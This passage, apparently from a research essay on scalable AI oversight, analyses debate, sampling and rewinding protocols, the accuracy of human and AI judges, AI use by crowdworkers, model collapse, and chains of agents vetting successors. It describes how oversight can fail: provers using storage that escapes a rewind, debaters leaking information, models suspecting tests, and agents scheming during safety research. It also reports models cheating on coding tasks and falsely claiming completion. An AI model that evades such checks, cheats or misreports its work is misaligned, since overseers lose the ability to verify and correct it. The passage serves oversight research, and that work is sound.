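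The second is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. By the reply's own account, this option "isn't amazing". It measures how much error the protocol can allow for while staying useful, but not how much error people make.

### Checking a sample of the answers

Debate also assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, asked whether a single untrusted system, the prover, could convince a verifier limited to a few human judgments.

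Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient method of this kind works for every computation that uses an oracle. For example, a computation might ask 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer would reverse the result, but a verifier who checks 100 answers at random has only a 1% chance of finding it, and the other answers don't help identify it.

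Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the computation. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Changing an early answer may alter which questions come later, so the definition requires recomputing those questions from the changed answers.

Their most economical protocol has three stages.

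1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover cannot change the list afterwards without being caught.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the answers on the list lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, puts those questions to the oracle, and accepts only if every answer matches.

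If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are false, each random pick misses them with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that every pick misses is therefore less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 0.135.$$

If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ are false, the output is right anyway because the computation is robust.

Suppose a computation uses 100,000 human answers and $\varepsilon=0.01$, so it can tolerate 1,000 false ones. The verifier asks people $2/\varepsilon=200$ questions. A prover who needs more than 1,000 false answers to change the result escapes detection less than 13.4% of the time. Raising the sample to 1,375 questions cuts this to one in a million. The sample would be no larger for a computation with 100 million answers, because its size depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the acceptable risk. But if a computation with 100,000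 answers can tolerate only one false one, $2/\varepsilon$ is 200,000, so checking every answer would take fewer questions.

These figures assume that the prover cannot break the cryptography. Another version of the protocol works even if the prover has unlimited computing power, but it needs more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

The protocol checks the prover's list against people's answers, so it again treats those answers as correct, but the argument can be extended to cover human mistakes. If the computation can tolerate 1% wrong answers and people are wrong on 0.5% of the questions on the list, the prover's false answers must stay below the other 0.5%, which takes a sample of 400 instead of 200. If people are wrong on 1% or more, no margin remains, however many answers the verifier samples. The error rate that matters is the one for the questions on this list.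 If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover may be able to influence which questions those are.

Inconsistent human answers cause a different problem. The protocol assumes the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and rejects after a single mismatch. If a person's answer matches an earlier one 99% of the time, an honest prover passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. A verifier could allow a few mismatches, but the published proof doesn't cover that version.

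Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. As with voting among AI agents, these measures help only when errors are independent. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, so the method does not yet cover tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

### When the person makes mistakes while checking

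Zhang and colleagues treat the human as a verifier rather than an oracle. Whether the AI's output is correct doesn't depend on the person's judgment, and the person may make mistakes when checking it. In their running example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule that an AI system claims is free of conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as that one speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks the relevant entries against the records. The organiser ends the review at the first failed check and accepts the schedule after enough passes.

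Three numbers describe check $i$:

- $q$ is the greatest chance that a false claim passes when the person performs the check correctly.
- $c_i$ is the least chance that the person performs it correctly.
- $a_i$ is the least chance that an honest AI system supplies what the check needs.

In the worst case, a badly performed check always passes. A false claim then passes check $i$ with probability at most $1-c_i(1-q)$. A true claim passes with probability at least $a_ic_i$. Over $n$ checks,

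$$\Pr(\text{accept a false claim})\le\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-c_i(1-q)\bigr],\qquad \Pr(\text{accept a true claim})\ge\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_ic_i.$$

Both products shrink as $n$ grows, so more checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. In one of the paper's examples, $q$ is 0.2 and the AI system always answers adequately. The person performs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and their accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check, as if from fatigue. The review should accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones.

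| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% | Yes |
| 11 | 1 in 21 million | 19.9% | Yes |
| 12 | 1 in 95 million | 22.0% | No |

Any number of checks from two to eleven works. It makes sense to stop at two if rejecting good work is a serious loss, and to review for longer if accepting bad work is dangerous.

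Sometimes no number of checks can both reliably reject flawed schedules and accept most perfect ones. A schedule with 100 requirements may break only one of them, so a random check finds the problem 1% of the time and $q$ is 0.99. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, a schedule must pass 332 checks to bring false acceptance below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a perfect schedule passes all of them is about $6\times10^{-16}$. To accept 80% of perfect schedules while keeping false acceptance below 5%, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 checks. Robustness removes this difficulty, which arises because a single conflict among 100 requirements is enough to make the claim false.

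Better checks can help more than extra ones. In another example from the paper, a person verifies the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). If they multiply the matrices again in full, they do so correctly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product might be accepted 6.2% of the time. A simpler test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Five such tests take the same total effort, reduce false acceptance to 3.3%, and still accept at least 91% of correct products. But these results depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also meet their targets of 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection.

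Nobody has measured $c_i$ for real reviewers. An average success rate would not be enough, because the bound has to hold whatever the AI system says, including when it gives accurate answers worded to make the check harder.

Even a protocol that guarantees a correct verdict leaves the debaters some freedom in how they reach it. Holland and colleagues study a debater who changes each reported probability by an amount too small to affect the outcome. In their model, the information these reports can reveal about an unrelated matter grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure information rather than changes in anyone's beliefs. But a debater could similarly choose among true arguments to influence how the judge sees later questions.

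### How accurate human judges are

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that an AI system was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with a chatbot and could change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

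Participants answered correctly about 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of them also read arguments for both options, which made no significant difference to accuracy overall but improved it when the model's answer was wrong.

For the second study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4. The freelancers' final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

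Doing the research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, whose members earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have grown more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, including ones that did not settle the question. Ten other people who did the research without AI help averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

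An error rate of about 26% is far above the 1% in the earlier examples, but it is not an estimate of $\varepsilon$. The researchers chose questions that would be hard for people without specialist knowledge, whereas a good debate should end in questions the judge can answer. Research also pushed people toward the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, which is more worrying because mistakes with a common cause would often survive a majority vote. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit their negative results to the simple protocols they tested and say these results reveal little about scalable oversight more broadly.

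Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one assigned answer and took questions from the judge, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

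Combining the judges' answers helped further. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level.

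Debate moved people toward the truth, but about a third of the verdicts were wrong even with the best group method. A protocol that needs 99% of its human answers to be right could not use whole debates of this kind as its basic questions.

### How accurate AI judges are

If a model replaces the human judge, its errors replace human ones. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges. In most runs, they either gave the judges no instruction about what to believe beforehand or told them to hold a true or false belief. Without such an instruction, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges were well behind the best models available when the study appeared.

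Going from three AI judges to seven brought no significant gain. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. This fits Christiano's worry about copies that share a weakness.

Harder questions can also make a verifier's approval less informative. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. In a stronger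 pair, with Gemini 3.1 Pro verifying GPT-5.5's answers, the verifier still accepted a much larger share of correct answers (73%) than of wrong ones (37%).

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined verdicts that could serve as rewards in training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Programs checked the verdicts against the known answers. In the comparison version, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

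The critic raised judges' macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and did not change it significantly in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of wrong solutions that judges approved. The share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning.

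In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer steps than a full debate.

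## What can AI oversight reset or renew?

A fresh ancilla is useful because its state is known and because swapping it for a used one removes the record of errors from the machine. In AI oversight, models restored from saved copies, new human judgments, and new data from the real world might do a similar job. The research on these doesn't compare them with ancillas, so in each case we need to check whether the new item's state is known and whether renewal removes the error that matters.

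### Questioning a model that cannot remember

Rewinding restores an AI model to a saved earlier state, so it has no memory of what came after. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak verifier can use rewinding to check a stronger model, the prover, without trusting it.

Rewinding the prover between questions helps because the prover then answers the second without remembering the first. For example, a prover might claim to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier asks for the colour of one country, then for the colour of a neighbour. If the prover remembers the first question, it can pass by naming a different colour, even if no valid colouring exists.

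Now suppose the verifier saves the prover's initial state and restores it before each question. The prover can't tell what else the verifier has asked, so it gives each country one fixed colour. If the map has no valid colouring, at least one border separates two countries of the same colour. On a map with 50 borders, a random check finds such a border at least 2% of the time, and 150 checks find one about 95% of the time.

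In general, if the saved state includes any random numbers the prover uses, the prover's reply from that state depends only on the question. The replies to all possible questions therefore form a fixed list, even if the prover never wrote it down. Computer scientists have efficient ways to check a long, fixed proof by reading a few symbols of it. The verifier can use these methods without receiving the whole proof if it rewinds the prover to the saved state before each question.

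Guan and colleagues apply this to robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The prover runs the computation and keeps an encoded record of every answer and step. The encoding makes any two records differ in many places, so the verifier can detect a record that doesn't lead to the claimed output by reading only a few symbols. The verifier then reads about $(\ln 6)/\varepsilon$ random answers from the record and checks them against the oracle, as in Chen and colleagues' protocol.

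If the output is false, this sample fails to expose it at most one time in six. Including failures of the other checks, the total chance of accepting it is at most one in three. The verifier can restore the prover to its starting state and repeat everything, and thirteen runs cut that chance below one in a million. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, each run takes 180 oracle questions.

The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The verifier has to read a description of the computation once, which takes about as long as the computation itself. After that, its work on each new input depends, up to logarithmic factors, only on the length of the input and output and on $1/\varepsilon$.

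Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for the same problem used a cryptographic fingerprint to keep the prover from changing its answers. Rewinding replaces the fingerprint, so the new guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues think this matters more now that AI systems are finding weaknesses in standard cryptographic assumptions. When they applied rewinding to Flock, an existing proof system for ordinary computations, the prover ran about twice as fast, partly because it no longer had to compute fingerprints.

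### Seventy-six questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that is given only six lit pixels of a digit and identifies it correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation queried it on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether most favoured a given digit.

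The number of views ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million), but regardless of that number, the verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle questions to bring the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. So few questions were enough because the computations were robust. A typical one could tolerate about 31% false answers, so 77 random picks would all miss the false ones with probability $0.69^{77}$, or about $4\times10^{-13}$. A computation that could tolerate only 1% would need about 2,800 questions for the same assurance.

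At the largest size, the verifier took an eighth as long as running the computation directly would have. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

The test provides little evidence about realistic oversight. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the computation was robust, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling about as many views without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, but the experiment included no such questions. It also left out the overhead of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a large model means copying its state before every question.

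### Storage that escapes the rewind

The guarantee fails if the prover can use any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A prover that can write to a file or database, or message another agent, could record the colours it has already named and look them up after each restoration. Even a clock might help it work out how many questions came before.

Many AI models now work as agents with this kind of access. The verifier can deal with this by running the prover inside a virtual machine and restoring the whole machine, but the software that saves and restores it must then be trusted. Rewinding is safe here only because the verifier decides when it happens. In the bank's replicas, by contrast, setting a counter back let a faulty computer sign two conflicting messages.

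Hilton and Irving had already used a saved model in their proposal for debates with unreliable human judges. Bob, the debater who tries to refute Alice's claim, may overrule human answers on a small fraction of questions. A full list of those questions would be far too long to write down, so the organisers save a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask Cliff whether to overrule the answer to a given question. They restore Cliff to its saved state before each question.

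Cliff's choices therefore cannot depend on how the debate is going. The organisers can sample questions from a chosen distribution to check that Cliff would overrule a small enough fraction of them. But the result holds only for that distribution. The debate may raise very different questions, and Cliff may overrule a much larger fraction of those. Alice and Bob both continue from Cliff's saved state, so in principle they know what Cliff will do. Cliff must also have worked out a good strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard.

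### What a reset leaves in place

An ancilla that reads 0 has no hidden contents. Operators know less about a saved model. They can check that every number in the file is unchanged, but they may not know how the model will behave.

Restoring the file removes what the model learned in one conversation. It doesn't change the weights (the numbers set by training), so every restored copy has the same biases and blind spots. A vote among the copies can't remove them. In most of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agents would not have been enough.

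Guan and colleagues' protocol tolerates these flaws in the prover. Their theorem covers any prover, including one that training has made deceptive, because the verifier checks the record against the oracle. The flaws matter when a restored model serves as the judge, or as the oracle by predicting what people would say. Its errors then count as human errors in the calculation, and rewinding doesn't reduce them.

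Suspicion of being tested can also survive a reset. During evaluations, some AI models write that they may be in a test. Restoring such a model erases its memory of earlier tests, but if the suspicion comes from training and from the look of the task, it will return in the restored copy. An evaluator who restores the model many times might get very consistent answers because the model suspects a test every time.

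Developers could go further back, to a version saved before training produced the unwanted habit. They would lose everything useful the model had learned since then, and they would need to know when the habit began.

### How much human judgment is still human

Reviewers who have seen an AI system's verdict can't unsee it, so the only way to get an uninfluenced answer is to ask someone else. Human judgments are therefore consumable, as ancillas are, and cost and expertise limit the supply. Replacing a tired or misled reviewer removes that person's particular errors, but the new reviewer's state is unknown, and they may share everyone else's misconceptions.

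The new judgment may also come from a machine. Much of the human input used in research and AI training comes from people who do short tasks online for pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand over to a model, so this early figure is not a good guide to paid work in general.

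The best recent measurement is much lower. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied Prolific, one of the most reliable recruitment platforms. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with records of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these users had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. That rate did not detectably rise over the period.

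Suppose three people vote on the answer to each question, and whether one of them uses AI doesn't depend on whether the others do. If each person uses AI 1% of the time, AI would supply two or more of the three answers on 0.03% of questions. If each uses it 40% of the time, that rises to 35% of questions. An answer written with AI may well be right, but it is no longer an independent check on the AI.

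The 1% figure may be too optimistic for oversight, because workers used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies, and work on hard questions about AI behaviour would probably be both. Sehgal and colleagues also saw only ChatGPT histories, although about three quarters of the people who donated them used another AI service more than once a month. On the other hand, the study included only people who used ChatGPT every week, and they may rely on AI more than other workers.

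AI use was also concentrated among a few workers. The top 5% accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and removing them would have cut the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. Their rate works out to about 5.5%, so a few test questions would rarely catch them. Payment decisions didn't discourage AI use either. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions visibly banned AI. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check.

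Other platforms may be worse. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have produced 16% of the data from Mechanical Turk, the only platform that stood out.

Researchers often can't tell when this happens. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. The paper concludes that reliable detection is not yet feasible for this kind of data. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

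### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

People can also pass on an AI system's errors while doing all the work themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, with five people per quotation. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw those labels as suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase.

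The suggestions also made the reviewers look more reliable to anyone who judges quality by how often reviewers agree. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five people agreed with 38% of them, up from 8% without suggestions. GPT-4's score also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human majority, because the human answers used to grade it had changed while the model had not.

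These were subjective questions, so some of the changed labels may have been as good as the originals. On questions with right answers, the form of the advice matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working unaided. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while people were right on 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

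Jain and colleagues then tried several kinds of help on these 280 sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided people if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and they did no worse than without help where it was wrong. Using people who had this help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

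In a later round, with more practised reviewers, showing the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy.

Sending uncertain cases to people is a sensible use of limited human review, but it misses the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 125 errors on the 1,638 sentences no person would have checked, more than it made on the 280 it was unsure about. Checking a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how common such errors are.

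Paying for accuracy may not be enough to make reviewers more critical. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of the mistakes in its labels, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### Models trained on their own output

If a model trained to predict human verdicts judges most cases, developers may train the next judge on that model's verdicts. Model collapse is the damage that builds up when models learn repeatedly from model output.

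A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, gives the simplest example. Take 100 measurements from a population, calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and let those two numbers define a model. Draw 100 new values from the model, fit a second model to them, and continue. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so with $n$ values per generation the average variance shrinks by the same factor each time:

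$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2.$$

With $n=100$, 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects for this shrinkage, but the model still collapses, because the variance almost always approaches zero over many generations. It now rises and falls by random percentages that average zero, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original.

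Without that correction, the mean also drifts. Each generation adds an error whose square averages $\sigma_t^2/n$, and these averages add up to $\sigma_0^2$ over all generations. The final model produces nearly the same value every time, and that value is typically as far from the true mean as a single measurement would be, even though the first model used 100 measurements.

Unlimited samples don't always help, because many systems are designed to favour likely outputs. Language models have a setting called temperature, and values below 1 make common words even more common. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that should output "heads" 60% of the time outputs it 69% of the time. A second model trained on that output produces it 84% of the time, and a third 96%.

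### How much real data prevents collapse

Now let each of the $n$ training values come from the real population with probability $r$ and from the previous model otherwise. Set the true variance to 1, and write $v$ for the model's average variance after many generations and $u$ for the average squared error of its mean. Real data keep the average squared distance between the model's output and the true mean at 1, so $v+u=1$. Each generation multiplies the old error in the mean by $1-r$, and sampling adds $v/(n-1)$ to its average square. In the long run, these effects balance:

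$$u=(1-r)^2u+\frac{v}{n-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{v}{1-v}=(n-1)(2r-r^2).$$

For 100 training values per generation, this gives the following.

| Real values per generation, on average | Variance that survives indefinitely |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |

Even one real value in a hundred prevents complete collapse, which agrees with the argument in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) that 1% real data changes the outcome. With 10,000 values per generation, the same 1% preserves 99.5% of the variance. In this example, the number of new real values matters more than their share.

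Keeping old data also limits the error. Suppose each generation adds a batch of model output to everything collected so far, including the original measurements. The second batch can add at most a quarter of the first model's squared error, the third a ninth, and so on. The total never exceeds $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots=\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's squared error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that accumulating real data can ease collapse, while training only on model output makes it inevitable.

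A bell curve has only two numbers to get right. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, studied models that choose among any number of outcomes, and cite evidence that adding a small, fixed share of real data is not enough. They describe the long-run behaviour of training with the equation

$$\dot\theta=\tau(\theta)-\theta+\mu(\theta_0-\theta)+\text{training error}.$$

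Here $\theta$ is the model's set of probabilities, $\theta_0$ is the human set, $\tau$ is the effect of temperature, and $\mu$ is the number of human examples per synthetic example. The first part of the equation moves the model toward its own temperature-adjusted output, and the part with $\mu$ moves it back toward the human data.

Marchi and colleagues prove that the model stays close to a stable balance between these two pulls if $\mu$ is large enough. Their condition requires far more human data when some outcomes are rare. At a temperature of 1 with no training error, it requires about eight human examples per synthetic one to model a fair coin, and about 20,000 if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%.

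These ratios are sufficient, but the proof doesn't show that they are necessary. At a temperature of 1, $\tau(\theta)=\theta$, so without training error the equation reduces to $\dot\theta=\mu(\theta_0-\theta)$. Any steady supply of human data then brings the model back to the human distribution, though a small supply takes longer. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much data a developer needs, but its focus on rare outcomes is correct.

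In oversight, rare cases are often the important ones. If one conversation in 10,000 reveals a dangerous behaviour, a batch of 100 new conversations has a 1% chance of including an example. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 conversations. A judge retrained on small real batches could keep the right average and still lose the ability to recognise the behaviour.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability depends on how good the first model was and how the training set grows, as well as on the share of real data. In practice, real and synthetic data often arrive mixed, and *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyses this case separately from training on model output alone.

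### Letting a verifier choose the data

Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, could replace new real data. The verifier only accepts or rejects each synthetic example.

In linear regression, a simple statistical model, repeated filtering and retraining provably moves the model toward the verifier's estimate, provided the amount of accepted data keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.25, 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34. Its error falls from 2 to about 0.12 in two rounds, then rises toward 0.5. Someone who tracked only the first two rounds would think the method was working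 very well.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real images. They then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images became much worse. With weaker verifiers, the generator improved less and sometimes deteriorated.

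The best verifier was trained on the 60,000 real images. In a second experiment, on news summaries, the verifier scored each summary against one written by a person. Filtering therefore still needed real data in both cases. The verifier's yes-or-no decisions gave the model indirect access to real data that someone else had already used. If the verifier is biased, the model inherits the bias, however many examples it sees.

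A verifier that learns from the model it is checking would lose this advantage. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* examines a related problem, in which a filter uses model-generated labels to select the variables available to a later model. If the labels have lost a real pattern, the filter may discard the variables needed to find it again.

### How far the parallel with noisy circuits goes

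A chain of models trained only on one another's output resembles the closed noisy circuits in the 1996 theorem, which receive no fresh bits after they start. In both, each stage gets information about the original input only through the stage before it, and processing alone can't restore what an earlier stage has lost. This part of the parallel is exact. New data, retained data or an outside verifier can help because each supplies information about the world that hasn't passed through the earlier models.

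In the circuit, noise removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining information at every step, so a larger machine lasts only slightly longer. A chain of models does not have to lose a fixed fraction each generation. If the bell-curve example starts with 100 values and doubles the number each generation, about 98% of the variance survives indefinitely with no new real data. This works because random sampling is the only source of error in that example. Adding more values would not stop the losses caused by a low temperature.

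Another difference is that noise raises the entropy of a circuit's bits, whereas model collapse usually lowers the entropy of a model's output. Ancillas carry away the added randomness, and real data restore the lost variety. A clean ancilla helps because it is blank, but new data help only if they contain information the model lacks.

Stored ancillas usually decay, but a file of human judgments collected before AI advice became common can sit on a disk almost without error, and AI developers can train on it as often as they like. However, the file doesn't cover kinds of AI behaviour that nobody had seen when people made the judgments.

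## Can each generation of AI vouch for the next without an outside check?

For new kinds of AI behaviour, one alternative to stored human judgments is to have the newest trusted AI system examine its successor, which then examines the one after that. This works only if errors do not build up along the chain, and nobody has yet shown that they won't.

### The plan and its premise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a sequence of agents that starts with Agent 0. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to assess whether Agent N+1 is safe. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, and people do a smaller share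 of the research each time.

The plan is structured like a proof by induction. The base case is that Agent 0 is not scheming. The inductive step is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so Agent N can do the research that Agent N+1 requires. If Agent N+1 will also do research, whoever assesses it must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. Aharonov and Ben-Or's correction circuit had to meet a similar condition to work again at the next level.

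The plan fails if Agent 0 is scheming and sabotages the research. It also fails if the researchers find no way to make Agent N+1 safe, although they would at least know they hadn't found one. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and ask what could go wrong when no agent is trying to do harm.

### Mistakes that nobody intends

The main worry is research that looks convincing but contains a mistake nobody notices. People can check a proof or a piece of code fairly reliably. It is much harder to decide what an honesty test on a small model implies about a larger one, and experts may all get it wrong. Researchers can't directly test whether a powerful system would cause a disaster if it could, because that would mean giving it the chance. They have to use safer tests and judge how much they can learn from them.

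Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find. Training rewards an agent for work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. After training, it might make only the other ten, and its work would look flawless to the reviewers.

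Some of these mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being examined. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review.

Shared weights add another problem, because copies of one agent tend to make the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. For illustration, suppose that the initial probability of scheming is 50%, that a safe agent passes every paper's test, and that a scheming agent passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would let a scheming agent pass every test, ten passes lower it only to about 9%, and a hundred more papers with the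 same assumption would hardly change it.

Most sciences recover from shared mistakes through trial and error. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone found the error.

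Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than a measurement, but they cite developers' own tests from 2026. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. The testers caught these cases, so the results are evidence that trained models misreport their work, but not that reviewers miss the misreports.

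### The case for self-correction

Christiano gave a reason for optimism in *Corrigibility* (2017), claiming that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. A corrigible system helps people stay informed about what it is doing, correct its mistakes, and remain in control of it.

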